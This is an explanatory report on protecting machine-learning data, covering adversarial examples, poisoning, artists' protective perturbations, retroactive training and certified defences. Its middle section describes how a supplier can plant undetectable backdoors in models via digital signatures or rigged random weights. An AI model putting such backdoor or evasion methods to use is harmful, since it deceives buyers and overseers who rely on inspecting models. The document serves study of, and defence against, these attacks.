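# Protecting Machine Learning Data Against Manipulation and Unauthorised Use: What Works Now and How Long It Can Last

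## What is being protected, from whom, and when a defence counts as working

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam, and an image generator learns from pictures and their captions. Somebody who can alter the examples can therefore alter what the software learns, and somebody who can alter an input once it is trained can often cause it to make a mistake. The study of such manipulation, called adversarial machine learning, developed alongside computer security, and spam filters were among its early subjects. More recently, photographers, illustrators and private individuals have used its techniques to try to spoil their own files for companies that collect them without asking.

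### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A model is a mathematical function, written f, with many adjustable numbers called parameters. To set them during training, a program feeds the model an example, computes how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The program repeats this for every example in the collection, often going through the whole collection several times.

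Most organisations adapt a pretrained model rather than train one from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned general patterns from a vast, mostly unlabelled dataset. Fine-tuning adapts it by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, an image generator fine-tuned on one illustrator's pictures can produce new pictures in something like her style.

During inference, a user gives the finished model a new input, and the model computes an answer without changing its parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, likewise separates attacks made during training from attacks made once the model is in use.

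### Adversarial examples

An attack at inference leaves the model alone and changes the input. Let x be a photograph and f(x) the model's answer, say "stop sign". An adversarial example is a second photograph, x + δ, for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δ| ≤ ε.

Here δ (delta) is the change, or perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the definition for any measure of distance between the two versions. For pictures, a common choice, and the simplest, is that no pixel value may change by more than ε.

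Many papers set ε to 8/255, as *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) did for photographs of faces. An ordinary digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and software usually divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 lets each number change by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while a value of 252 can rise only to 255, the maximum. Hardly anybody would notice this change on one pixel, but a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels holds three million values, and whoever makes the perturbation chooses whether each one goes up or down.

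Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss on fixed examples. To find a δ that produces an adversarial example, an attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input in small steps that raise the loss, cutting δ back whenever a step exceeds the limit ε. In symbols, with L for the loss and y for the correct answer, the attacker tries to make L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while |δ| ≤ ε.

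*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that the limit exists partly because pixel values have a valid range and partly because a manipulation that people notice tends to fail. The limit also keeps the problem meaningful, since an opponent free to replace the whole picture can defeat almost anything. But ε is only a rough measure of whether people will notice a change. The same 8 steps can be invisible in a busy photograph and show up as speckle on a flat blue sky. For some kinds of file, the size of the change does not matter. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malicious software, which its author can change as much as they like as long as it still does its damage.

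All of this assumes access to the model under attack. Without it, the maker of a perturbation usually optimises it against a surrogate model, one they do have access to. If the perturbation also fools the target, researchers call this transfer. It happens often enough to be useful, which is surprising at first because separate teams may have trained the two models. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains adversarial examples by saying that models rely on faint statistical patterns in images that human perception discards. Vassilev and colleagues give much the same account but only as a possible explanation, which seems safer.

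### Poisoning, backdoors and purification

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model is itself wrong. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters. The attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts rejecting genuine mail.

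Damage of that sort shows up in routine accuracy checks, but a backdoor is harder to spot. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture, to some of the training examples and gives them all the same false label. The trained model answers normally until an input contains the trigger, when it returns the attacker's label. To use a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training data before training and to the model's inputs afterwards.

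Purification means processing a file to remove a perturbation while keeping what people see in it. Compressing or resizing a picture can do this by accident. Deliberate methods add random noise to drown out the perturbation, then use a generative model to reconstruct a clean picture from the noisy one.

### Two parties with something to defend

An operator runs a model and wants to keep manipulated data out of its training set and inputs. Examples include a hospital that uses a model to read scans and an email provider with a spam filter. An attacker wants to make the model misbehave.

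A data owner is in nearly the reverse position. She publishes files and wants to stop others from training on them or recognising people in them. Her opponent is the trainer, who scrapes published files and builds a model on them. She has no control over that model, but she can alter her files before publishing them, using the attacker's techniques. This alteration is called a protective perturbation. Some protective perturbations target inference and aim to make an existing model misread the picture. Others target training. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced the name "unlearnable examples" for pictures with small, imperceptible noise meant to make a model trained on them useless on clean data.

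Zhang and colleagues write the data owner's problem as two conditions on the published version x′:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and F(g(x′)) ≠ y.

The condition on the left keeps the picture good enough for human viewers, with d measuring its distance from the original. In the condition on the right, F is the unwanted system, y is the output it is built to produce, and g is whatever happens to the file between release and use, including purification. The data owner controls only x′, while the trainer controls both g and F.

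Because the two defences use overlapping techniques, progress in one can set back the other. A better purification method helps an operator who has taken in poisoned files, but it hurts a data owner whose protective perturbation it removes. Training methods that tolerate manipulated examples have the same two effects. A single company may be on both sides, because it operates its own service and also trains on pictures it scraped from other people.

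The terms in the research papers reflect this muddle. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) follow the convention of the poisoning literature and call the person who protects her photographs the "attacker" and the company that scrapes them the "defender", using an exclamation mark to acknowledge how strange this sounds. Zhang and colleagues call the same two parties the "protector" and the "adversary".

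The parties also differ in when they have to act. The table lists four common defences. Crawlers, in the last row, are programs that follow links across the web and copy what they find. A site's operator can ask them to stay away, refuse their requests, or require visitors to pass a test showing they are human before they can reach the files.

| Defence | Who defends | Who commits first | Can the defence change later? |
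|---|---|---|---|
| Training-set cleaning: removing suspect examples before training | Operator | The attacker, by releasing the poisoned file | Yes. The operator can clean the stored data again with a better method, but then has to retrain the model |
| Input filtering: checking or purifying inputs before the model answers | Operator | The operator, by putting the filter into service | Yes, for inputs still to come |
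| Protective perturbation: altering a file before publishing it | Data owner | The data owner, by publishing the file | Not for copies already scraped; only for new files |
| Crawler blocking: refusing access to the file | Data owner, or the site that hosts the file | The data owner or host, by setting up the block | Yes, for future visits; earlier copies stay with whoever took them |

"Commits first" refers to a particular file or filter. An operator who moves second against data poisoning has a fixed target, because the poisoned file will not change while the operator looks for ways to catch it. The operator is still not safe, since the attacker may well have read about the cleaning method beforehand. With input filtering, the attacker moves second and can shape each new input around a filter already in service, though the operator can replace the filter. Protective perturbation is the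 only defence in the table whose maker moves first and then cannot revise the move. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a formal security game around that fact.

### An illustrator in 2023

Suppose an illustrator posts forty pictures to her website in the spring of 2023. Before posting, she runs each one through a program that adds a protective perturbation, such as Glaze, which a University of Chicago team first released that March. Scientific American has reported on working artists who do this. The program computes the perturbation against models available in 2023. Her pictures look almost the same as before, but a generator of that period fine-tuned on them is supposed to learn the wrong style.

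A crawler copies the forty files that summer, and they end up in a data set. In 2026 a trainer takes them out, perhaps purifies them, and uses them to fine-tune a generator of a newer design. This is retroactive training, the use of a later learning method on data that one person protected and another scraped years earlier. Even if the illustrator has since installed every update of her program and replaced every picture on her site, the scraped copies still carry the 2023 perturbation.

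She is also unlikely to learn whether the protection worked. She may never have access to the trainer's model, and if imitations of her work do appear, she cannot easily tell whether they come from the protected files, older unprotected ones, or pictures that other people reposted.

### Three tests of success

Security researchers define what a defence is for with a threat model, a description of what the opponent wants, can change and knows. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a claim of safety cannot be disproved without it. If the goal and the limit on changes stay the same, the difficulty of the test depends on the opponent, so it helps to distinguish between unaware, informed and later opponents.

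An unaware opponent does not know that the defence exists. The attacker sends inputs designed for an unprotected model. The trainer scrapes pictures and trains on them as usual, with only the compression and resizing that platforms apply to every upload. Carlini and colleagues call this an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no reason to study it separately. Their view fits operators better than data owners, because an attacker has picked a target and has every reason to find out how it is defended, whereas a trainer with millions of scraped files may not care about a few dozen protected ones.

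In an adaptive attack, the opponent knows how the defence works and designs an attempt to defeat it. Cryptographers have demanded that defences be tested against such opponents since the nineteenth century. Kerckhoffs' principle assumes that the opponent knows the method, so security should depend on at most a small secret, such as a key, that can be replaced if it leaks. A defence whose method must stay hidden fails this standard. Data owners find it hard to meet because a trainer can run a tool available to thousands of artists on his own pictures and compare the versions before and after. The Glaze team has kept its source code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, which may delay them but does not count as security under Kerckhoffs' principle.

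A proper informed test requires more than running existing attacks on their default settings. Those attacks give little evidence that a defence works, because their developers tuned them against older defences. Random trials give even less. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million tries have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure, while an opponent who searches for that one case may find it directly. The evaluator therefore has to work out why the defence stops known attacks and then build one that gets around the reason. If the new attack fails, that is still only modest evidence that the defence works, because the evaluator may not have been inventive enough.

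What each side can see also matters. For an operator, the harder test is when the attacker has full access to the model, which the literature calls white-box. For a data owner, as Zhang and colleagues note, the harder case is black-box, where she knows nothing about the trainer's model and her protection depends entirely on transfer from a surrogate model.

A later opponent has methods that did not exist when the defence was made, and may defeat it without knowing about such defences. Someone training a model in 2026, for example, may defeat a protective perturbation simply by using a model that processes pictures differently from the surrogate of 2023. Zhang and colleagues argue that protection should carry over to new systems in the long run, because the gap between human and machine perception has survived a decade of design changes. That could be right for newly protected pictures. But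 even if every future model can be fooled by some perturbation, it may not be fooled by the one already in the illustrator's files. The Glaze team itself warns that a future algorithm might leave previously protected art exposed.

Nobody can test a protection today against future models and attacks, but there are two substitutes. The first is to try old protections on models that came after them, which shows how they fared against those models but not whether they will work against the next one. The second is a certificate, a proof that a prediction or an accuracy figure holds for every manipulation within a stated limit, including manipulations nobody has thought of yet. Vassilev and colleagues note that much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, while most machine learning defences are used because they appear to work. A certificate also covers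 only manipulations within its limit. If the proof covers changes of up to 8 steps in a pixel value, it does not apply to an attacker who changes one pixel value by 9.

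## Formal arguments: what follows when one side must commit first

The illustrator published her pictures in 2023, three years before the trainer chose a model to train on them. That order has consequences whichever program she used, and some of them can be deduced without experiments.

### Two versions of the game

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues define two games, in the cryptographic sense of contests with fixed rules that specify when a protection succeeds. A data owner perturbs photographs of herself before posting them. A trainer scrapes the photographs and her name to build a face-recognition model. He wants the model to recognise her in later photographs that she could not perturb, such as security camera images.

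The static game, the standard one in research on poisoning, has a single round:

1. The data owner perturbs her photographs X and publishes the result, X′.
2. The trainer collects X′ with her name attached and trains a model f.
3. The model receives a new, unperturbed photograph of her and returns a name.

She wins if the name is wrong and an idealised judge, which the paper calls an oracle, decides that X′ still looks close enough to X. The game ends there, so a protection that works against the models of its day counts as a permanent success.

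In each round of the dynamic game, the data owner publishes another batch of photographs, perturbed with whatever tool she now prefers, and the trainer adds it to his collection. He can train on all or part of the collection, using any method known by then. Both can change tactics between rounds, her face may change, and new people may start posting, but the batches already in the collection stay the same.

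### Retroactive training

Suppose that in round i the trainer finds a method that resists every perturbation she used up to some earlier round j. He then trains on the batches up to round j and ignores the later ones, even if their perturbations are much better.

Suppose a woman posts ten photographs a year from 2021, protecting them with a tool that she replaces with a better one in 2023 and again in 2025. In 2026 a new recognition model comes out, which the two later tools can fool but the 2021 tool cannot. The trainer uses the twenty photographs from 2021 and 2022, and the model recognises her.

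More generally, let Mᵢ be the set of training methods known by round i. A batch still protects her in round i only if every method in Mᵢ fails on it, and she is safe only if this holds for every batch big enough to train on. Researchers add methods to the set and hardly ever lose one, so a batch that has stopped protecting her is unlikely to do so again, even if she later publishes a better protected one.

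The trainer does not have to know that a user has protected her pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe an "oblivious" trainer who waits for a better model and applies it to pictures scraped before that model came out. This helps him because nobody could have computed the perturbations in those pictures against a model that did not exist yet. An adaptive trainer does not have to wait. He runs the public protection tool on his own pictures and trains his model to treat the protected and unprotected versions alike. Both approaches defeated the face-photo tools that the researchers tested.

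The paper works through one short exchange to show why supporters of such tools were wrong to hope for an arms race, with better perturbations answering better models. The trainer runs his most accurate model first and turns to one more resistant to perturbations whenever the accurate one is unsure. Two users could get around this by colluding. One perturbs her photographs so that the model takes them for the other user's, and an ordinary photograph of the other user then produces a confident wrong match. The trainer responds by checking whether the matched picture is perturbed. The users could beat that check only if they had designed for it before they posted.

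### A secret for every data owner

An obvious remedy against the adaptive trainer is for each data owner's tool to draw secret random numbers and use them to shape her perturbations. Her perturbations might then still work against a model trained to resist those on other people's pictures.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that existing tools do not work this way and that designing one that does is an open problem. They also doubt that it would be enough, because the oblivious trainer does not try to learn her perturbation from other people's pictures. He only needs a later model that happens not to react to it, and keeping the random numbers secret does not prevent that. Replacing the secret later would not help either, because it would not change the files the trainer already has.

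### Where the argument weakens

Retroactive training requires the trainer to have kept the files. No perturbation can affect whether the trainer keeps them, but a law requiring their deletion would. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also hope for legislation, specifically limits on the use of face recognition.

The old files must also still be worth training on. Faces meet this condition unusually well. The paper cites earlier research in which a model trained on pictures of a person at 20 reliably recognised the same person at 30. An illustrator's style may last as long, but much other data goes out of date. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may want to protect screenshots of their working procedures from companies training software agents. A redesign of the software could make such screenshots useless before anyone breaks the protection. The trainer would then need recent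 files, which may carry recent perturbations.

Finally, learning methods have to become more resistant to old perturbations, because a more accurate model is no use to the trainer if the old perturbation still fools it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with perturbations computed against four models from 2015. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among a model's five best guesses. The perturbations cut the four models' combined accuracy from 93 per cent to zero. On the same pictures, the best model from 2018 scored 79 per cent, two from 2019 scored only 61 per cent, and one from late 2020 scored 86 per cent. The dip in 2019 would not have held the trainer back, because he is free to pick the best model so far. The experiment perturbed inputs to finished models rather than training data, so it is indirect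 evidence about retroactive training.

The argument makes no difference to many people, because they already have unprotected photographs online. A trainer can restrict the training data to pictures posted before the first protective tools appeared, so even a perturbation that fooled every future model would not help these people.

*Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the paper, notes that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept such a final verdict. The commentary agrees that legislation holds the most promise in the long run, but recommends technical protection as a stopgap because laws take time to pass and differ between countries. Permanent protection is impossible if the dynamic game's premises hold, but a delay of a few years is still worth having if the pictures lose their value or a law is passed in the meantime. However, people may mistake the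 delay for permanent safety. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that trust in the tool will lead users to post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline.

The value of a delay depends on how quickly protections fail. If, for illustration, each protection had a 30 per cent chance every year of being broken, regardless of what happened in earlier years, 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, would still be intact after five years.

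| Years the picture stays useful | Still protected at 30% a year | Still protected at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 35% |

The rates are invented, and real failures would not be independent. Tools that use the same surrogate models may well fail together, so either most of them survive or hardly any do. A data owner who published batches protected by three unrelated tools at the same time would need all three to hold. At the higher rate, the chance that all three still hold after five years is about half a per cent.

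### Can each generation of models be fooled afresh?

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful. They think the gap between human and machine perception is inherent to every model trained in small loss-reducing steps. Each new class of systems, including agents that act on what they see, should therefore give data owners a new way to protect their data.

The claim is plausible for the systems they survey, but it concerns the technique, while the data owner has to rely on a particular file. Compare two statements, where F is a model and δ a perturbation within the permitted limit:

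- For every F there is a δ that fools F.
- There is a δ that fools every F.

To protect a published file permanently, a single perturbation would have to fool every model, which is a stronger condition than each model being fooled by some perturbation. Suppose there are just two models, one from 2023 and one from 2026, each fooled by a different perturbation, and that no single perturbation fools both. A picture published with the 2023 perturbation is then unprotected as soon as the trainer switches to the 2026 model.

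The data owner's perturbation has to work on every model the trainer will try while the picture is worth having, but not on every possible model. Transfer from one model to another provides some of this coverage. She could also try to fit several perturbations into one file, but they would have to share the same small limit ε, and Zhang and colleagues say that almost nothing is known about how protective signals interfere when combined. She also cannot compute a perturbation against a model that has not been built yet.

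The survey acknowledges much of this. Its conclusion describes an opponent who moves second, "with the asset in hand and unlimited attempts", against a protector who cannot revise the file. It recommends no longer promising absolute prevention and instead judging protections by the burdens they impose, the permissions they can enforce and the evidence they leave behind. Renewal does help people who keep publishing new work and can accept losing control of the old. That might include a photographer covering current events, but not somebody trying to keep her face out of a database.

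Zhang and colleagues also find that researchers have tested most protections mainly on static or weakly adaptive opponents. Of the 48 entries in the survey's table of methods for spoiling training, 25 are marked as non-adaptive and only three as resistant to purification. Testing has been better for perturbations meant to stop a finished generator from editing or imitating a picture. The survey labels 18 of the 34 methods in that table as tested against a countermeasure aimed at the protection, but cautions that the label means only that somebody ran such a test. All these tests used methods available at the time, so they provide little evidence about a trainer who waits for better ones.

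### When the operator buys a finished model

An operator who inspects collected data before training has the advantage of moving second. An operator who buys a finished model also moves second, but inspecting the model may be useless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that the company that trained the model, here called the supplier, can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, meaning no test whose running time stays practical as the model grows.

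In one example, a bank pays a supplier to build a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the supplier has kept a secret key that lets it make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it, and the supplier sells this service to applicants. Formally, the supplier has two programs. The first produces the altered model h and the key. The second takes an input x and the key and returns a nearby input x′ for which h gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h from an honestly trained model.

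One construction works with any model and uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it. The supplier adds a checker to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer. Ordinary inputs fail the check, so the model answers them as usual. An inspector who reads the model's code might notice the checker, but without the key no efficient program can find an input that triggers it. The proof assumes, as digital signatures do, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

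A more elaborate construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes many cosines of the input with randomly drawn settings, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. The network's answer is the sign of the total. The supplier runs the agreed training program faithfully but draws the random settings from a rigged source with a hidden regularity. Adding the key to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about π. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and the answer flips.

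The inspector could tell the rigged numbers from honest ones only by solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve these problems, and much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on them. A fast method for solving them would remove the guarantee and break much of that encryption. This backdoor also has a practical weakness, because anyone who sees an input both before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other.

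The signature construction applies even to training methods that nobody has invented yet. If a future method produced models with no adversarial examples, a supplier could still deliver an altered version that behaves identically in every efficient black-box test but has an adversarial example for every input. This is a serious obstacle to certifying a model from an untrusted supplier as robust.

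The result does not cover an outsider who secretly adds poisoned files to an operator's training set. Goldwasser and colleagues say a backdoor planted this way would probably not meet their strong definition of undetectability, because existing methods can detect the statistical traces it leaves.

The strongest 2022 constructions use networks with only one hidden layer, a single layer of computation between input and answer. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend the approach to modern image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), gives a stronger guarantee for a class of deep networks, where even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of telling the altered model from an unaltered one. These networks must begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input,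 and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between inputs by more than a set factor. The backdoor works differently from the earlier ones, making two distinct inputs produce almost the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the 2022 cosine backdoor gives its owner less power than an outsider can get without the key by using ordinary adversarial examples, so even an undetectable backdoor can add little to what an attacker can already do.

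### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can try to prevent the backdoor by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the supplier used them in the agreed program. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the approach suits only buyers who know how to train the model but lack the computers. Fine-tuning the purchased model is simpler but may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that fine-tuning leaves its parameters unchanged. A buyer who noticed that the parameters had not changed would have reason to be suspicious.

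The 2022 paper also analyses smoothing, which averages the model's answers over randomly altered copies of the input. Smoothing neutralises a backdoor triggered by input changes that are small compared with the added noise. A supplier who knows the noise level in advance can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, so the buyer is worse off for committing to a noise level first.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, look for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them, and compare this to washing one's hands to remove unseen germs. They start from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. For example, a program might add whole numbers and keep only the last two digits, but give wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 37 and 45, the user picks a random number, say 68, and asks the program for 37 + 68, which gives 05, and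 for 45 − 68, which wraps around to 77. The user then asks for 05 + 77 and gets 82. Each run makes three requests, so it goes wrong at most about 45 per cent of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The random number protects the user because it comes after the program is finished, so whoever planted the errors could not know which sums the user would ask for. The data owner, however, draws her secret randomness before publishing, and it stays in the file while the trainer tries one model after another.

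For a model that predicts a number, Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea with straight lines. Given an input that may contain a trigger, the operator picks two random points on a line through it, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so both predictions are probably good. The operator draws a straight line through the two predictions, extends it to estimate the value at the original input, repeats this with other pairs of points, and takes the median of the estimates. The model is never run on the suspicious input itself. Smoothing lacks this advantage because it runs the model on points close to that input, and a supplier can corrupt the whole neighbourhood.

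The method needs no new labelled examples, and the number of queries to the model does not grow with n, the number of values in an input. But the two points usually lie far from the input, so small errors in the model's answers grow by a factor of roughly n. If the correct answers contain only harmless random noise, a refined version reduces this factor to about n^(9/10). Ignoring constants, that is about 500 instead of 1,000 for inputs with a thousand values.

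Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any malicious choice among models that are accurate on average, a definition broad enough to include attacks not yet invented. The operator can check average accuracy on a small sample and need not trust the supplier about anything else. This guarantee holds only for tasks where the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of such a simple rule for recognising a road sign in a photograph, and Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work for real-world models.

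## Mathematical guarantees for training sets and inputs

Road sign recognition requires a guarantee that holds however complicated the learned rule is. Operators can get one such guarantee for inputs and another for training sets, both by taking a vote and calculating how many votes an attacker could change. A data owner instead needs a limit on how much a trainer's model can learn from her files.

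### Certifying an input

Smoothing was first used as a defence without a proof. Two teams then proved guarantees that were smaller than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) later gave the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise.

The operator makes many copies of an incoming picture and adds a random amount to every pixel value in each copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The model labels all the copies, and the operator returns the most common label. Let p_A be the share of copies that get this label and p_B the share of the runner-up. Then no change to the picture can alter the answer if its Euclidean length is below

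R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Euclidean length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a bound on it limits the total change, whereas the ε in most papers limits the change to each value separately. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve below which that share of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is therefore 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the vote splits 90 to 10, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

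When an attacker shifts the picture by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which model would lose the most votes from that shift while still labelling 90 per cent of the original copies correctly. In that model, the boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. Its share of correct votes falls from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − |δ|/σ). With σ = 0.5, that is about 75 per cent for a shift of length 0.3 and exactly half for a shift of 0.64. No other model that labels 90 per cent of the original copies correctly can lose more votes, so the limit applies to all of them, including designs that did not exist in 2019.

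An operator never knows whether a picture has already been altered, but the certificate still applies if it has. If the received picture has a radius of 0.64 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original would have got the same label. The label may still be wrong, because the certificate only establishes that nearby pictures share it.

A certified radius of 0.64 is small for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which holds 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, produces a perturbation of length 12.2, nineteen times the certified radius. An attacker confined to that radius could change about 417 values by 8 steps each. Spreading the change evenly over the whole picture would alter each value by 0.4 of a step, which is less than an ordinary image file can store.

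More noise gives a larger radius but makes the copies harder to recognise. On ImageNet, which has a thousand labels, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0. The model used for the 0.5 result classified 67 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, while the one used for the 3.0 result classified 44 per cent correctly. These results date from 2019, so they illustrate the trade-off but may not be the current best.

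Certifying is also slow, because the operator has to estimate p_A by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each picture through the model, taking 110 seconds per picture, and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the operator can conclude only that p_A is at least 99.993 per cent, which limits R to about 3.8σ. An R of 12.2 would require noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, over three times the full range from black to white.

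Answering without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, though the program declined to answer on 12 per cent of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker who cannot force a wrong answer within the certified radius can still push the vote so near a tie that the program keeps declining, which is also dangerous when a car needs to read a stop sign.

### Certifying a training set

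For poisoned training data, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, let separately trained models do the voting:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns a file into a number, sorts the training examples into k separate groups. For pictures, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. The operator trains one model on each group.
3. All k models label a new input, and the most common label wins.

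Adding or deleting a file changes one group and therefore at most one vote. A vote that moves from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. Suppose there are 250 models, of which 160 vote "stop sign", 60 vote "speed limit" and the rest vote for other signs. In the worst case, 50 insertions or deletions leave "stop sign" and "speed limit" tied at 110 votes. Ties go to whichever label comes first in the operator's list, so the certificate covers 50 changes if "stop sign" comes first and 49 otherwise. Altering an existing file counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the same certificate covers about 25 altered files.

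The hash must depend only on the file itself. If it also depended on a file's place in the collection, one extra file could push thousands of others into new groups and change many votes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the rule and aims each poisoned file at a particular group, because the calculation already assumes that every poisoned file flips a vote in his favour. The method therefore passes Kerckhoffs' test, and the guarantee holds whatever the poisoned files contain. Training must be repeatable, however, since a model that came out differently on each run might change its vote without any attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the files and fix the random settings.

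The guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not work without poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. If models trained on clean files would correctly read a stop sign with a white square on it, an attacker who stays within the limit cannot make them misread it by poisoning the training data. But a square that also fools clean models is an ordinary adversarial example, and cleaning or partitioning the training set does not protect against it.

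The number of poisoned files this tolerates varies greatly with the task. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. The figure was 20 on German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Nine is roughly one file in 5,500.

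Each model is less accurate because it trains on only a fraction of the data. Splitting CIFAR-10 among 250 models leaves each with 200 photographs. That many images would be enough to learn the rough shapes of digits, but not much about what separates cats from dogs. Using fewer groups would make each model better, but k models can never tolerate more than about k/2 changes to the training data, even if they all agree.

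*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable. If an accurate model needs at least n clean examples, a collection of N examples supports about N/n groups, and the paper conjectures that no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned files, give or take a constant factor. If the conjecture holds, partition aggregation is close to the best possible defence, provided the operator uses the learning method that needs the fewest examples. With N at 50,000 and n at 200, a unanimous vote tolerates about 125 changes. A future method that learned equally well from 50 examples would raise this to about 500. Progress in learning would therefore make this operator safer, even though it threatens the illustrator's old files.

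Later variants improve on the original but have the same limits. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several models on each example, in a fixed pattern that restricts how many votes the example can affect, and obtains larger certificates. Other variants draw the groups at random, so their guarantees hold only with high probability.

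When the attacker can change labels but not pictures, the operator can get a much stronger guarantee, because every model can train on all the pictures without their labels and use only its own group's labels. With this version, Levine and Feizi certified half the CIFAR-10 test pictures against more than 300 false labels. On MNIST the figure was over 600, with accuracy still above 93 per cent.

### New algorithms and new kinds of manipulation

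If a picture has a certified radius of 0.64, even a far better attack program published in 2030 would find no adversarial examples within that radius, apart from the 0.1 per cent allowance for sampling error. The program would search the same set of nearby pictures that today's attacks search, and the proof covers every picture in that set, however an attacker might find it.

The guarantee may not cover a new kind of manipulation. Rotating a photograph of a road sign by a few degrees hardly changes it for a driver, but it alters pixels across the whole picture, so the change has a Euclidean length far above 0.64. The attacker needs no new algorithm for this, only a way of changing the picture that the operator did not plan for. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be extended to cover such cases using the vote shares alone, because for any longer change, some model with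 exactly the same vote shares would give a different answer.

Operators can certify robustness to other kinds of change by using other kinds of noise. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a general method that works with almost any form of noise, which determines how the guarantee measures the size of a change. For example, randomly flipping training labels protects against a limited number of false labels. But an attacker who knows which noise the operator chose can pick a manipulation that is too large under that measure for the guarantee to cover.

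An attacker can get past the limit in partition aggregation by planting more files or, less obviously, by poisoning something the models have in common. If an operator fine-tunes the same pretrained model on all 250 groups, poison in that model's original training data can affect every vote at once. The certificate would still cover the fine-tuning files, but not the earlier training data. Levine and Feizi's label-only method makes the same trade-off, since its models share all the pictures and its guarantee therefore covers only changes to labels.

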